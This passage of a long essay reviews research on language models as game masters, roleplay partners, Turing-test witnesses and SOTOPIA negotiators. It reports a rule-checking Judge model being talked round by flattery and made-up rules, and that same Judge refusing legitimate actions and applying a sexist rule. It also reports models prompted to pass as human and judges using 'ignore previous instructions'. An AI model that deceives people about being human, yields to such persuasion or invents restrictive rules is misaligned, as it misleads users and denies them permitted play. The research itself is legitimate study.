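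Accounts of the study disagree about whether people took part. UC San Diego's announcement, *From Chatbots to Dice Rolls*, reports that the models played against one another and against more than 2,000 experienced players whom the researchers recruited. Felton (2026) repeated the figure in *Scientists Forced AI Language Models To Play Dungeons & Dragons*. But Zeng and colleagues' abstract describes models playing the Dungeon Master, the heroes and the monsters, and mentions no human players. Live Science reports only that people can play any of these roles.

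Trials of AI game masters usually involve about a dozen players, so researchers would be unlikely to leave a trial with 2,000 out of their abstract. The announcement is also imprecise about one of the models, giving GPT-4 where the paper has GPT-4o. Most likely, the simulator allows human players, but the scores come from games played only by models. Whatever the 2,000 people did, the study ranks three models and reports no scores comparing them with people.

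*Personas in Groups* measured creativity and group cohesion in the text of 985 human games, then had models replay seven of them with the same characters, opening situation and order of turns. These seven games had five to seven players and ran from 69 to 502 turns. The models' games were more cohesive and less creative than the human ones, and giving the models simple personas did not make their games match the human ones.

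The study covered only seven games, the researchers call it preliminary, and text-based scores measure creativity only roughly. But the result resembles what happened in Edinburgh, where the AI praised the ketchup soup and added little to the scene. Too much cohesion can also keep new material out, since a group that always kept to the subject would never have heard of Owen's brother. This matters for using models as substitute players, which Joshi, Ajmeri and O'Hara propose in *Towards LLM-Agents That Play Dungeons & Dragons Using Iterative Prompting* for sessions that somebody has to miss. One agreeable stand-in is probably fine for an evening, but with three, the remaining human would have to supply most of the surprises.

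### One player and an AI game master

In *Static Vs. Agentic Game Master AI for Facilitating Solo Role-Playing Experiences*, Jørgensen, Tharmabalan and colleagues (2025) built ChatRPG, a game for one person, and tested it with people. The player picks a setting, such as fantasy or post-apocalyptic, creates a character and types what the character does.

The first version relied on one long prompt. Each time the player typed something, the program sent GPT-4 the whole history of the game, along with instructions for one of three kinds of input (doing, saying or attacking). Eight experienced players tried it. All of them said they would play again, but many complained of inconsistencies, such as the number of enemies changing or the game master losing track of an item the player had just picked up. These problems got worse the longer they played. Jørgensen and colleagues attributed this to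 the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. When the history exceeded that limit, the beginning of the story dropped out.

The second version divides the work between two agents, which are models that can reason in steps and call tools. The Narrator tells the story, and the Archivist reads each new passage and records new or changed characters and places in a database. In one example, the player swings a sword at a guard's arm to disarm him. The Narrator calls a battle tool, which reports that the guard has lost 12 of his 40 hit points and missed his return blow. The Narrator then writes that the sword strikes the guard's shoulder and that he winces but keeps hold of his weapon.

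The program does the arithmetic, so this avoids the shifting numbers. But the player tried to disarm the guard and wounded him instead, because the battle tool handles only hits and damage. A human game master would probably have asked for a harder roll and, if it succeeded, made the guard drop his sword.

In the main study, 12 people played both versions and preferred the second, rating it higher for intelligence, flow and immersion, among other things. The second version changed the memory, the reasoning and the tools all at once, so the study can't show which of these made the difference. The study is good evidence that an AI game master improves when it keeps proper records, but both versions were AI, so it doesn't show how either compares with a human game master.

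### A coherent story that players cannot change

Berlaimont, Vanwichelen and colleagues (2026), in *CriticaLLM*, automated a complete short adventure for a group. The players choose a theme and characters, explore three rooms and fight a boss at the end, under a simplified version of the Dungeons & Dragons rules. One model acts as game master. Another, the Judge, reads everything the players type and rejects actions that break the rules or don't fit the story. Nine experienced players tried the system and answered a questionnaire with four options, from "no" to "yes". Here are their answers in pairs:

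| Question to the nine players | No or rather no | Yes or rather yes |
|---|---|---|
| Did the game respect its theme and plot? | 0 | 9 |
| Was the story coherent? | 1 | 8 |
| Were the enemies' choices believable? | 0 | 9 |
| Did you become attached to the characters or world? | 3 | 6 |
| Did it understand what you intended? | 5 | 4 |
| Did your choices have an impact? | 6 | 3 |
| Were there interesting surprises? | 7 | 2 |
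| Did it feel like an intelligent agent? | 6 | 3 |

Most players therefore got a sound story but had little effect on how it went. This is a serious failing in a game master, because the freedom to do anything is the main difference between a tabletop game and a gamebook with numbered choices.

Berlaimont and colleagues blame part of it on memory. To keep prompts short and replies quick, their system gives the model a summary of the plot and only the last three phases of play. It also attaches notes to squares on the map, so a chest that somebody smashed is still smashed when the players return. But a promise to a prisoner isn't tied to a square, so unless something else preserves it, the model will have no record of it four phases later.

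They also describe a conflict between two of their own goals. Coherence, as they define it, requires the main plot to stay roughly as the model first wrote it, while adaptability requires the story to change when players do something unexpected. If the heroes decide to join the villain, the game master can't achieve both. Jørgensen and colleagues also cite a survey which found that models tend to comply too readily with players, so one player's whim can permanently derail the story.

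The definition makes this conflict sharper than it has to be. A story can be coherent because it contradicts nothing the players already know, or because it follows a plan. Owen's brother contradicted nothing they knew. If Ruth had planned an evening about smugglers, she could have dropped half of it without anyone noticing, because the plan was only in her notes. A good game master sticks to what has happened at the table and is flexible about everything else. CriticaLLM retains the plan but loses much of what the players did.

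The Judge makes matters worse when it rejects too many actions. All nine players had at least one action rejected. Six thought the rejections were mostly legitimate, and six thought the checks were easy to get around. In one case, the Judge would not let a player shoot an arrow at a ghost because ghosts are not physical. In another, it stopped a female character from exploring alone because she was "a girl", though it let a male character do the same. Arguing with the Judge sometimes worked. Berlaimont and colleagues tried 11 kinds of persuasion on it, including flattery, begging and made-up rules. Of the four models they tested, Gemma 2 gave in least often, and much less often than Llama 3.3, a far larger model.

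They also measured how much the stories repeat. They had each of the four models write 200 plots for the same theme and characters, and turned each plot into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They compared plots by cosine similarity:

similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The result is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The average was above 0.7 for all four models. Gemma 2 repeated itself least, Llama 3.3 and Mistral Small did so much more, and the villains varied more than the plots. A group playing one adventure would hardly notice the repetition, but somebody starting a tenth game with the same model would. Nobody compared the models with human game masters, so it is unclear how bad this is. If two hundred human game masters were given the same theme and heroes, their stories would also overlap a good deal.

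The fourth model was GPT-4o-mini, and all four are small or old by the standards of late 2026. The best current models would probably understand players' intentions better, and they can take in far more text at once, so a designer today would not need to discard everything beyond three phases. But newer models don't necessarily fix the problem. In NCP-Bench, a 2026 test summarised by HyperAI, models narrate stories based on film synopses while a user types whatever they like. The best of six models, GPT-5.2, kept only 42% of its stories intact for 20 turns. GPT-5.2 is well behind today's best models, so this figure may already be out of date.

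### Helping a human game master

Giving the model a smaller job avoids many of these problems. *CALYPSO* (Zhu, Martin and colleagues, 2023) presents an assistant for Dungeon Masters that works inside Discord, the chat service on which many groups play. It turns a monster's table of statistics into a short description and helps brainstorm details when players ask about something unplanned. Later researchers praise the idea but criticize the output. Jørgensen and colleagues say the assistant occasionally invented details, some creative and some wrong, while Berlaimont and colleagues say it often made things up and repeated itself.

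Invented details do far less harm when a model assists a human Dungeon Master than when it runs the game itself. If CALYPSO describes a goblin with wings, the Dungeon Master can remove the wings or keep them before the players see the description, whereas an AI game master's description goes straight to the players.

*Adventure AI*, the podcast in which a human Dungeon Master selects and edits ChatGPT's ideas, shows how this works over a longer period. *Co-Creativity at the Table* covers three seasons, from 2023, 2024 and 2025. The chatbot, which the group calls Alex the Language Lord, wrote encounters, riddles and backstories, described rooms aloud through a synthetic voice and appeared as the villain in the first season. The players were mostly pleased with what it produced.

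The human Dungeon Master still had to make the game work. He limited items that Alex handed out with unlimited uses, played minor characters, and ruled on the dice. In the preparation episodes, he left out encounters Alex proposed that were too long for a single-session game.

The worst moments came from Alex's plot twists. At the end of the first season, the heroes reached the final room and found that a rival group had already beaten the villain. Then the villain woke up and wiped them out after what the Dungeon Master called a "one-saving-throw fail", meaning that a single bad roll decided the outcome. In the fifth season, the story turned out to be about another character, and one player joked that they had been side characters all along. Both twists might work in a short story, but at the table they denied the players the ending they had spent the evening working toward, and the Dungeon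 Master had to deal with the complaints. CriticaLLM's players described the same weakness, though here a human was running the game.

These complaints became rarer. The study counts 15 concerns about players' control over the story in the first season, eight in the fifth and none in the twelfth. Remarks about the AI missing context fell from nine to four to one. The first season used GPT-3.5, and later models could take in much more text. The group also learned to tell Alex what they had decided, which they forgot to do at first. Because the study covers one podcast and one researcher did all the coding, it can't show how much of the decline came from better models and how much from the group's new habits.

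The study found no sign of Alex, the AI, managing the group as Ruth did when she noticed that Mina had picked up her phone. But nobody asked it to or discussed using it for that, and during play it mostly produced text on request. The finding shows which tasks people thought to give the AI, and it may have been capable of others.

### The hobby's objection

Many players think this research has the wrong goal, because the point of the game is to make something up with other people. A Dungeon Master who tried ChatGPT 5.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash for TechRadar said it would be a "dark future" if they replaced game night.

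The objection applies even to good models. Better models would eventually answer it if the value of a session were in the story it produced, but most campaigns would make poor novels, and their players treasure them anyway. Owen enjoyed the knot on the bow partly because Ruth thought of it for him on the spot, when she could have ignored him. In the podcast, an AI changed this relationship in a small way. When the players complained about the quality of a riddle, they blamed Alex, the AI, although the Dungeon Master had picked it. This made him less answerable to his friends for what he put in front of them.

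People who play alone can fairly reply that they have no human partner to choose instead. Jørgensen and colleagues built ChatRPG partly for lonely people, and they note that many people can't play because the game requires a group and a game master. Others have too few partners. In *AI Models Tested on D&D to Assess Long-term Decision Making*, Aeson's thread on the hobby forum EN World, one player looks forward to an artificial Dungeon Master for games with just his wife. With two people, one normally has to run the game. If a model ran it, both could play and still make something up together.

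Another player in the thread had tried ChatGPT as Dungeon Master several times over the years, most recently after the news about D&D Agents, and it had failed again. When asked why, the chatbot listed what it lacked, starting with a stable hidden world in which, for example, the duke remains the murderer throughout. A model's explanation of its own failure is weak evidence, but this one matches what the experiments found. The chatbot also rated itself excellent for solo play, where some fluidity does less harm. That is plausible too, because a changed clue in a group game may undo one player's deduction in front of the others, whereas a solo player can ignore the change and carry on.

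The experiments haven't properly tested the case for AI game masters in solo play, though. Jørgensen and colleagues compared their game master with an earlier version of itself. A solo player's real alternatives are a video game, a gamebook or a forum campaign with strangers. Callison-Burch and colleagues collected 896 forum campaigns, which had eight players on average. These campaigns are slow, but they let people play with other people. Researchers could offer lonely players a choice between a forum campaign and an AI game master, and see which they were still playing a month later.

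## Passing as a person in conversation

The best-known test of whether a machine can stand in for a human began as roleplay between people. In the imitation game that Alan Turing described in 1950, a judge exchanges typed messages with two hidden players, a woman and a man pretending to be a woman, and tries to pick the woman. *Who are you?* (2026) recounts that Turing then replaced the man with a machine and asked whether the judge would be wrong as often. In most later versions, now called Turing tests, a machine pretends to be human, and the other player is a human of either sex who isn't playing a role.

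In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, the cognitive scientists Jones and Bergen (2025) reported that judges picked a machine over a real person as the human 73% of the time when the machine was given a character to play. Their journal article, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026), added longer games. They recruited 126 undergraduates at UC San Diego and 158 people through Prolific, a site that pays research participants. Each person played eight rounds, four as the judge and four as the human witness.

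The judge saw a split screen and typed to both witnesses at once, in messages of up to 300 characters. After at most five minutes, the judge had to say which witness they thought was human, how confident they were, and why. The program delayed the machine's messages according to their length, so that the judge would not recognize it by its speed. The median game lasted 4.2 minutes and eight messages.

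### The same model with and without a character

All the language models received the same basic instruction: they were about to take part in a Turing test and should convince the judge that they were human. The researchers added the rules, recent news and facts that the human players would know, such as the pay. In some games they also gave the model a persona, an introverted 19-year-old who knows internet culture and uses slang. As a check on the judges, some games used ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows simple rules. This table shows how often judges picked each machine over the human:

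| Machine | Students | Prolific workers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

The persona doubled the rate at which judges took GPT-4.5 for a person. Without it, GPT-4.5 did not do significantly better than ELIZA in either group. It had the goal of convincing the judge but no character to play, so it probably stayed close to the helpful Assistant its developers had trained it to be. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says the models can appear human but may be less able "to figure out what it would take to appear human-like".

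The persona was also partly the researchers' work. They had tried five prompts and seven models beforehand and kept the combinations that worked best, whereas a curator at the Edinburgh shows chose among the AI's lines during the performance.

In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) left most of this work to ChatGPT. They described their experiment to it and asked for a prompt that would make a language model a credible imitator. The suggested prompt described a Finnish student or working adult aged 18 to 35 who writes short, sometimes incomplete sentences, forgets details and avoids constant friendly validation. The researchers added only an instruction to match the length of the human's answer. ChatGPT 5.2 then played that character, in Finnish, against real Finns.

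Finnish looked like a hard case, because models see less of it in training and its everyday form differs a lot from the written standard. Segersven and Henttonen predicted in advance that judges would catch the model. Of 36 final verdicts, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and three undecided. They summarise this with an identification ratio:

IR = (correct − incorrect) / (correct + incorrect + undecided) = (17 − 16) / 36 ≈ 0.03

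Perfect judges would score 1, and judges who guess would score about 0. With only 36 judges, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.36. At the upper end, judges would be right about twice as often as wrong, so the experiment can't establish a tie. But it does weaken Bergen's remark, since by 2026 a model could work out for itself roughly what would make it seem human.

### What a win rate above half means

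Suppose 100 judges each chat by text with Ruth and with a model, then must name one of them as the human. If the judges can't tell them apart, about 50 will name the model, as they would by guessing at random. If 36 name the model, the judges can partly tell them apart. If 73 name it, the judges have also noticed a real difference but drawn the wrong conclusion from it, since reversing every verdict would make 73 of them right.

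GPT-4.5 with the persona won 185 of 254 games. If judges had guessed at random, it would have won about 127, with a standard deviation of about 8, so its score was more than seven standard deviations above chance. Each judge met this version only once, so a few gullible judges could not have produced the result.

Turing gave a figure of 70% for how often an average judge would be right after five minutes, and many people treat it as the pass mark. *Who are you?* points out that this was a separate prediction about machines around the year 2000. Jones and Bergen count a machine as passing when judges do no better than chance.

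A 50% pass rate means that judges can't tell a model from a person only if they compare the two directly. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), each judge talked to one partner and decided whether it was human. Judges accepted GPT-4 as human 54% of the time, well below the 67% for real people.

Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025) argue in *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever* that a machine can't logically be more human than a human, so a rate above 50% means the experiment was flawed. Jones and Bergen reply that judges compare each witness with their own ideas of a person and an AI. Real people fit those ideas to varying degrees, and a machine can fit them better than most people do. Jones and Bergen add that the human witnesses might have matched GPT-4.5 if they had also been told to play an introverted 19-year-old. These witnesses, recruited from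 Prolific, were 39 on average and had no character to play.

### What judges asked and what gave people away

Judges made small talk in 61% of games and asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in half. They tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. The reasons they gave most often for their verdicts were the witness's writing style (27%) and the flow of the conversation (23%). *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023) found a similar pattern in a public online test of earlier models, where style accounted for 35% of the reasons and social and emotional traits for 27%.

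Knowledge counted for little because it no longer separates people from machines. Turing imagined judges asking about chess and arithmetic, which were hard for machines in 1950. Now a wrong answer is better evidence of a person than a correct one. Some of the most accurate verdicts came from judges who decided a witness was human because it didn't know something an AI would know, so a model has to hide much of what it knows to pass.

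Judges were least accurate when they asked about the weather or human experience, perhaps because the training text contains many descriptions of both. They did best when they typed something bizarre or told the witness to ignore its previous instructions. These tactics were rare, and the judges who used them may simply have been better at the task.

The Finnish judges also relied on style, and it usually misled them. In 23 exchanges, judges took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human. They were right in two, wrong in 15 and undecided in six. In earlier imitation games between groups of people, language had been the most reliable clue, and even Finnish Somalis who had grown up in Finland found it hard to pass as majority Finns.

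In one exchange, the judge asked what advice each witness would give their ten-year-old self. The first said not to stress about what others think and to do the things you like, even if they're a bit embarrassing. The second said to start exercising earlier, that there was no hurry to choose a career, and to buy Bitcoin on turning 18. The judge picked the first witness as human because of a missing comma and a slangy verb, but that witness was the model, and the person had given the more specific and funnier answer.

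### Longer games and stricter judges

Five minutes may be too short to detect a machine, so Jones and Bergen repeated the test with a fixed 15 minutes and 205 new Prolific workers. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5, so they used GPT-5 with the same persona. The median conversation grew to 22 messages. Judges picked GPT-5 as the human 59% of the time, Llama 56% and ELIZA 17%.

Both language models therefore passed again, though by less than before. The drop from GPT-4.5's 76% among Prolific workers could be due to the longer game or the change of model. Llama was the same model in both tests, and its rate fell from 65% to 56%. With about 150 Llama games in each test, that drop could easily be chance, but we would also expect it if extra time helps judges a little.

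Models did worse in other experiments. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (2025) followed Turing's own instructions, with a man imitating a woman as the comparison and no time limit. Rahimov and colleagues report that its judges identified GPT-4 Turbo, a 2023 model, 97% of the time. They also ran two tests of their own. In the simple one, a person chatted with one partner for two minutes and then guessed whether it was an AI. In the stricter one, the judge had five minutes with both a human and an AI. The judge and the human worked as a team, and each earned a bonus if the judge guessed correctly. An off-the-shelf model passed the simple test and failed the strict one. Because the strict test changed the time, the pay and the number of partners at once, the results don't show which change exposed the model.

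Jones and Bergen take ELIZA's 23% as evidence that judges could spot a weak machine, but Rahimov and colleagues see careless judging, since nearly a quarter of the verdicts named a program from the 1960s as the human. Some judges had a reason, such as thinking that an AI wouldn't be so rude. If many of the others were guessing, that would pull every machine's rate towards 50%, so a mediocre imitator could seem to match a human. This weakens the case for Llama, but it can't explain GPT-4.5's result, because random guesses would never push a rate up to 73%.

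Fifteen minutes of constant chat may be a harder test than the Finnish games, which lasted 30 to 100 minutes. Each participant in those games judged one conversation while answering questions in another, and the median judge asked only five questions.

Researchers have studied group conversation less. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues put 17 people and 19 models into chat rooms of four for three minutes, then asked everyone, including the models, who the humans were. The people sometimes took models for humans. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), models wrote entire group discussions, and participants picked the real discussion 61% of the time. Both studies are a little closer to a game table, where several people talk at once, but in the second the models never interacted with a person.

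Passing as human is still much harder for AI systems in speech than in text. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), listeners accepted real English speakers as human 87% of the time, and none of 11 AI systems reached 38%. The systems included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are no longer current. Owen would hear the model's voice at a table or on a stage, so the text results overstate how well the systems tested in text would have passed as human there.

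### From passing to playing

The persona result is direct evidence about roleplay, because it shows that a model given a short description can play an invented person well enough for strangers to choose it over a real one. It also suggests that judging a model by its default behaviour underestimates how well it can play a role.

The judge, however, is an interrogator. When Owen invents a brother, he wants Ruth to accept him and build on him. A judge who mentions a brother is probably setting a trap, so a witness does best to give a plausible answer and add nothing the judge could check. An introverted 19-year-old works very well as a character here but would work poorly in a scene, because the other players would have to do most of the inventing. Jones, in the university's announcement, calls the test "a game about lying for the models". Players at a table, by contrast, all know that the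 ferryman isn't real, and they can stop to discuss him.

The people in these tests also don't need looking after. If Mina had been a judge, she would have lost nothing by getting bored, and no witness would have had a reason to win her back. The human competitors were also strangers. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) distinguishes convincing a stranger that you are human from convincing people that you are a particular person. Owen and Mina have played with Ruth for nine sessions, so they know her as a particular person. The students in San Diego, who could ask one another about campus life, were harder to fool than the Prolific workers, and they had far less in common than a gaming group does.

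A defender of the test can reply that these objections are reasons to run a longer test with better judges. Every other measure, whether it counts distinct voices or asks for a score out of ten, depends on a theory of good roleplay, but an imitation test doesn't. If Owen and Mina played for a year with a hidden game master, they could judge it by anything they noticed, including whether it brought back the lantern or saw that Mina was bored. If they still couldn't tell whether it was a person, it would be hard to name anything a human partner would have given them that the model didn't. Turing made a similar argument about intelligence, and Jones and Bergen call the test a measure of "substitutability", which is close to what we want to know.

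I think this answer is right about failing to notice the lantern or the boredom, if the players really would notice. But the standard is less neutral than it sounds, because the verdict depends on what judges believe about machines. Once Finns learn that models write good colloquial Finnish, the same answers may fail.

A test of whether a model passes as human also penalizes any difference from people, including one that makes the model a better partner. A game master that remembered every object from every session would help its players, but they would soon recognize it as a machine. The prompt that ChatGPT wrote for the Finnish test allowed the model to forget details and answer evasively. A model that followed this prompt in Ruth's place might pass as human but lose track of the lantern.

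## Acted social situations with private goals

A witness in a Turing test only has to seem human, but a character in a scene usually also wants something, which the other player has to work out. *SOTOPIA* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) tests this by giving each of two players a character and a private goal. The players then improvise until one of them leaves or they reach 20 turns.

GPT-4 wrote 40 characters and 90 situations, which the researchers checked and corrected by hand. Each character has a job, a personality, values, some public information and a secret. Benjamin Jackson, for example, is an environmental activist who hides that he is descended from an oil tycoon. Friends, relatives and romantic partners see each other's whole profile except the secret, acquaintances see a few basic facts, and strangers see nothing. On each turn, a player can speak, make a gesture, do something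 physical, stay silent or leave. The players' goals can be compatible, as when two strangers at a party look for a mutual friend, or they can conflict, as when friends share a blanket and one wants warmth while the other wants space.

### Scoring a haggle over a phone

In one scene, a graphic designer called Zane is selling a new Samsung phone for $650, and Giselle, an art student, wants to buy it. Giselle's private target is $454, with a penalty for paying much more and a bonus for paying less. Zane's target is $610, so at least one player has to miss their target.

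In a recorded game, a person playing Giselle pointed out that a shop would charge about the same and include a warranty. Zane came down to $620 and mentioned that this was slightly above his target. Giselle then offered $400, arguing that nobody could be sure the phone was really new.

Suppose they settle at $500. A rater following the instructions might score Giselle like this:

| Dimension | Range | Giselle | Reason |
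|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 0 to 10 | 6 | Paid $46 over the target |
| Believability | 0 to 10 | 9 | Haggled like a student with little money |
| Knowledge | 0 to 10 | 2 | Learned Zane's target, which is of little lasting use |
| Secret | −10 to 0 | 0 | Never revealed the $454 |
| Relationship | −5 to 5 | 0 | Parted on the same terms as before |
| Social rules | −10 to 0 | −1 | Hinted that Zane might be selling altered goods |
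| Financial and material benefits | −5 to 5 | 2 | Saved $150 (the instructions allow 1 point for winning a pizza) |

*SOTOPIA-π* (2024) defines the overall score as the plain average of the seven dimension scores, which here is 18/7, or about 2.6. The maximum is 40/7, or about 5.7, because two of the dimensions can't go above zero. If Giselle had paid exactly $454 and scored 10 for the goal, the overall score would have risen only to 3.1, so it is better to look at the goal score separately.

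### People against GPT-4 in 2023

Each situation has five pairs of characters, which makes 450 tasks. To compare GPT-4 with people, Zhou and colleagues picked 20 tasks that were especially hard for GPT-4. People played 40 scenes with GPT-4 and 20 with one another, without knowing whether their partner was GPT-4 or a person. GPT-4 and human raters then judged the results.

| Player and partner | Goal score from GPT-4 | Goal score from human raters |
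|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, playing with a person | 4.85 | 5.25 |
| Person, playing with GPT-4 | 5.95 | 6.53 |
| Person, playing with a person | 6.15 | 6.05 |

People scored about a point higher than GPT-4, but with human raters the lead was statistically significant only for people playing against GPT-4. The choice of tasks also favoured people, because the researchers picked the 20 tasks for being difficult for GPT-4 and nobody looked for tasks that people find hard. The gap would probably have been smaller over all 450 tasks.

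The differences in how people and GPT-4 played are more informative. People used 16.8 words per turn and GPT-4 used 45.5, partly because it kept restating what its partner had said before answering. As the buyer of the phone, GPT-4 sometimes opened with its exact target of $454, so any concession would take it above its target. When two characters disagreed about what music to play, GPT-4 tended to suggest that each choose a few songs, while people held out for their own choice. Such a compromise is polite, but it often ends the scene because it resolves the disagreement the players were acting out.

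The GPT-4 judge's scores matched human scores well on goals and poorly on several other measures. For scenes played by models, the correlation was 0.71 for goals, 0.45 for believability and 0.22 for secrecy. The judge was also too lenient about broken rules and leaked secrets. Zane's lines in the phone scene read like GPT-4's. If they are, the judge didn't mark him down for giving away his target, because GPT-4 averaged a perfect 0 for secrecy in its games with people.

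The judge could be badly wrong about believability, the measure that matters most for roleplay. It gave Llama 2, which often failed to stay in character, an average of 8.1 out of 10, while human raters gave it 4.3, though on a smaller set of scenes. Human raters also agreed little with one another about believability, scoring only 0.2 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

### One writer or two players

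In these games, each player sees only their own goal. Many researchers who simulate conversations skip this condition and have one model write the whole exchange. Zhou, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Is this the real life?*, measured how much easier that is. They ran the 450 tasks in three ways, with two models from 2023, and had GPT-4 score how far the characters reached their goals:

| How the scene was made | GPT-3.5 | Mixtral 8x7B |
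|---|---|---|
| Two players, each seeing only their own goal and secret | 6.95 | 7.49 |
| Two players who can also see each other's | 7.45 | 8.30 |
| One model writing both sides | 8.44 | 8.40 |

Seeing the other player's information closed most of the gap for Mixtral but only a third of it for GPT-3.5. The rest of the gap comes from the single writer's control over both characters. A player who knows that Zane wants $610 still has to talk him down, whereas a writer can have him agree. In the haggling scenes, the single writer reached a deal 94% of the time and the separate players 30%. Separate players often walked away when a deal looked unlikely, which is sensible when the targets are far apart.

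In the scenes about a mutual friend, the single writer uses information that its characters shouldn't have. Donovan and Benjamin, strangers at a party, each have a list of five friends, and only Jacob is on both. In the single writer's version, Donovan makes small talk and then asks, "Speaking of friends, do you know Jacob?" If Donovan couldn't see Benjamin's list, he would have only a one in five chance of naming Jacob first. On average, the shared friend came up 13% of the way through the single writer's conversations and 39% of the way through those between separate players.

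Zhou and colleagues asked graduate students to compare a conversation written by one model that knew both characters' goals with a conversation between two models that each knew only its own. The students thought the single model's conversation sounded more like real people. The separate models were long-winded and repeated themselves. Readers who see only a transcript will therefore tend to prefer the single model's version, without noticing that neither character had to find out what the other wanted.

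The researchers then trained GPT-3.5 on 1,252 scenes by a single writer and had it play as a separate player again. Its conversations sounded about as natural as the single writer's, and it closed 93% of the deals, but it barely improved at finding the mutual friend. In one scene, it guessed Chris and then Demetrius, neither of whom Benjamin knew. It had learned to guess a name early, which works only for a writer who has seen both lists. The high deal rate was also suspect, since a player can close nearly every sale by agreeing to whatever the other one asks.

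This affects how much we can conclude from simulated roleplay. If one model had written the whole ferry scene, it could have planned Owen's brother before describing the boat and had Mina's confession ready. The dialogue might be excellent, but nobody would have had to listen to a partner, whereas Ruth had a second to respond to a brother she had never heard of. A polished scene by one model is evidence that it can write dialogue, but not much evidence of how well it would respond to a partner whose next line it can't choose.

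In some parts of a game, one author normally controls several characters. A game master who plays two guards arguing at a gate writes both sides and should know what each guard wants. Scenes like this become a problem when researchers treat them as a rehearsal for playing with people.

Using a separate copy of a model for each character is fairer, but the copies still behave differently from people. In *Imperfectly Cooperative Human-AI Interactions*, Cohen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ran 2,000 SOTOPIA-style scenes in which GPT-4o played both an AI agent and the person dealing with it. Then 290 people took the human part. In the simulated job negotiations, the outcome depended mostly on the personality the researchers assigned to the simulated person, but with real people it depended mostly on how the AI behaved, especially whether it showed some of its private reasoning.

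Part of this contrast may come from the sample, because 265 of the 290 participants scored high on agreeableness, leaving little variation to detect. The analysis also compares the sizes of effects without testing whether each is significant. These limitations are less likely to explain the disagreement in ratings. In most cases, a model's ratings of the conversations with real people agreed only weakly with those people's own ratings. In a scene with an AI sales agent that had reasons to mislead, showing the agent's reasoning raised the model's ratings of its truthfulness but lowered the customers' ratings.

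### Newer models and plans that can fail

GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 are now out of date, and researchers have run many later models through the same scenes. *Probabilistic Modeling of Intentions in Socially Intelligent LLM Agents* (2025) reports goal scores with GPT-4o as the partner. Over all the tasks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 8.42, GPT-4o 8.19, OpenAI's o1 8.09 and DeepSeek-R1 7.92. On the hard tasks, GPT-4o led with 6.97 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 6.20. The models trained to reason at length before answering, o1 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than GPT-4o on either measure.

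GPT-4o's 6.97 on the hard set isn't directly comparable to the 6 or so that people scored in 2023, because both the set and the partners have changed. *Enhancing Social Intelligence in LLMs with Hierarchical Reasoning and Utterance-Level Goal Rewarding* (2026) describes the set as 70 tasks, whereas the people played 20.

A model's score depends heavily on its partner. In *SocialRL* (2026), one small model trained with a method called Sotopia-RL scored 6.92 on the hard tasks with one partner and 4.34 with another, and averaged 5.09 across four partners. *Towards Communication-Efficient Social Intelligence in Language Agents* (2026) reports 3.00 for the same method. Scores from different papers therefore can't be compared directly, even when the test has the same name.

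Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) reported the most recent scores in *What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?* and also checked whether the characters had actually solved their problem. In one of their examples, Maya asks her colleague Leo for help with a client pitch. If she can attend, she wants him to review her slides, and if she can't, she needs him to present. Only Maya knows whether she can attend. If Leo replies "Don't worry, I'll take over", he sounds kind, but his answer is wrong in the half of cases where she can attend.

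Each scene therefore has two versions that differ in one private fact, and no plan works in both. After talking, the players separately write down what they agreed. A program checks that the two records match and fit everyone's private conditions, and a model judge checks that the conversation supports them. Here are six of the 13 models, with the share of scenes that passed both checks:

| Model | Goal score (out of 10) | Passed both checks |
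|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 7.47 | 20% |
| GPT-4o | 9.12 | 51% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 9.61 | 52% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.63 | 76% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 9.75 | 81% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 9.54 | 82.5% |

The goal scores are now so close to the maximum that they barely distinguish the models. Luna scored slightly higher than Gemini 3.7 Flash but failed almost half its scenes. Across all 13 models, 36% of the conversations with a goal score of at least 8 failed one of the checks. A judge can evidently mistake a pleasant conversation for one in which the characters got what they wanted.

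The partner in every scene was Qwen3-8B, the weakest model in the table. Since both players' records have to match, some of the failures counted against GPT-6 Astra may be its partner's. Kang and colleagues also had no people play the scenes, so it isn't clear how 81% compares with what two human colleagues would manage. But the steep rise from GPT-4o to GPT-6 Astra suggests that the one-point lead people had in 2023 has gone.

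Groups are harder because a player has to keep track of who knows what. *SOTOPIA-TOM* (YS, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has 160 workplace scenes for three to five players, who can speak to everyone or send private messages. In one scene, a manager, a finance officer and someone from human resources plan layoffs, and the human resources player must not reveal that a certain employee is on protected leave. The researchers scored whether players shared what they should, asked for what they needed, kept secrets and did so quickly, then combined the four scores into one between 0 and 1.

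GPT-5, the best of six models, reached 0.62 with an extra step that prompted it to work out what the others knew and wanted. Asking was the weakest skill by far. In 80% of the cases where a player failed to ask properly for something it needed, it never asked at all. Players exchanged most of the useful information in the first four rounds, then talked for about 14 more and shared little else of use. GPT-5 is no longer among the best models, so newer ones may ask more. Asking would matter at Ruth's table, where a good game master often moves the story along by asking a player what their character remembers.

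### A good scene with a bad score

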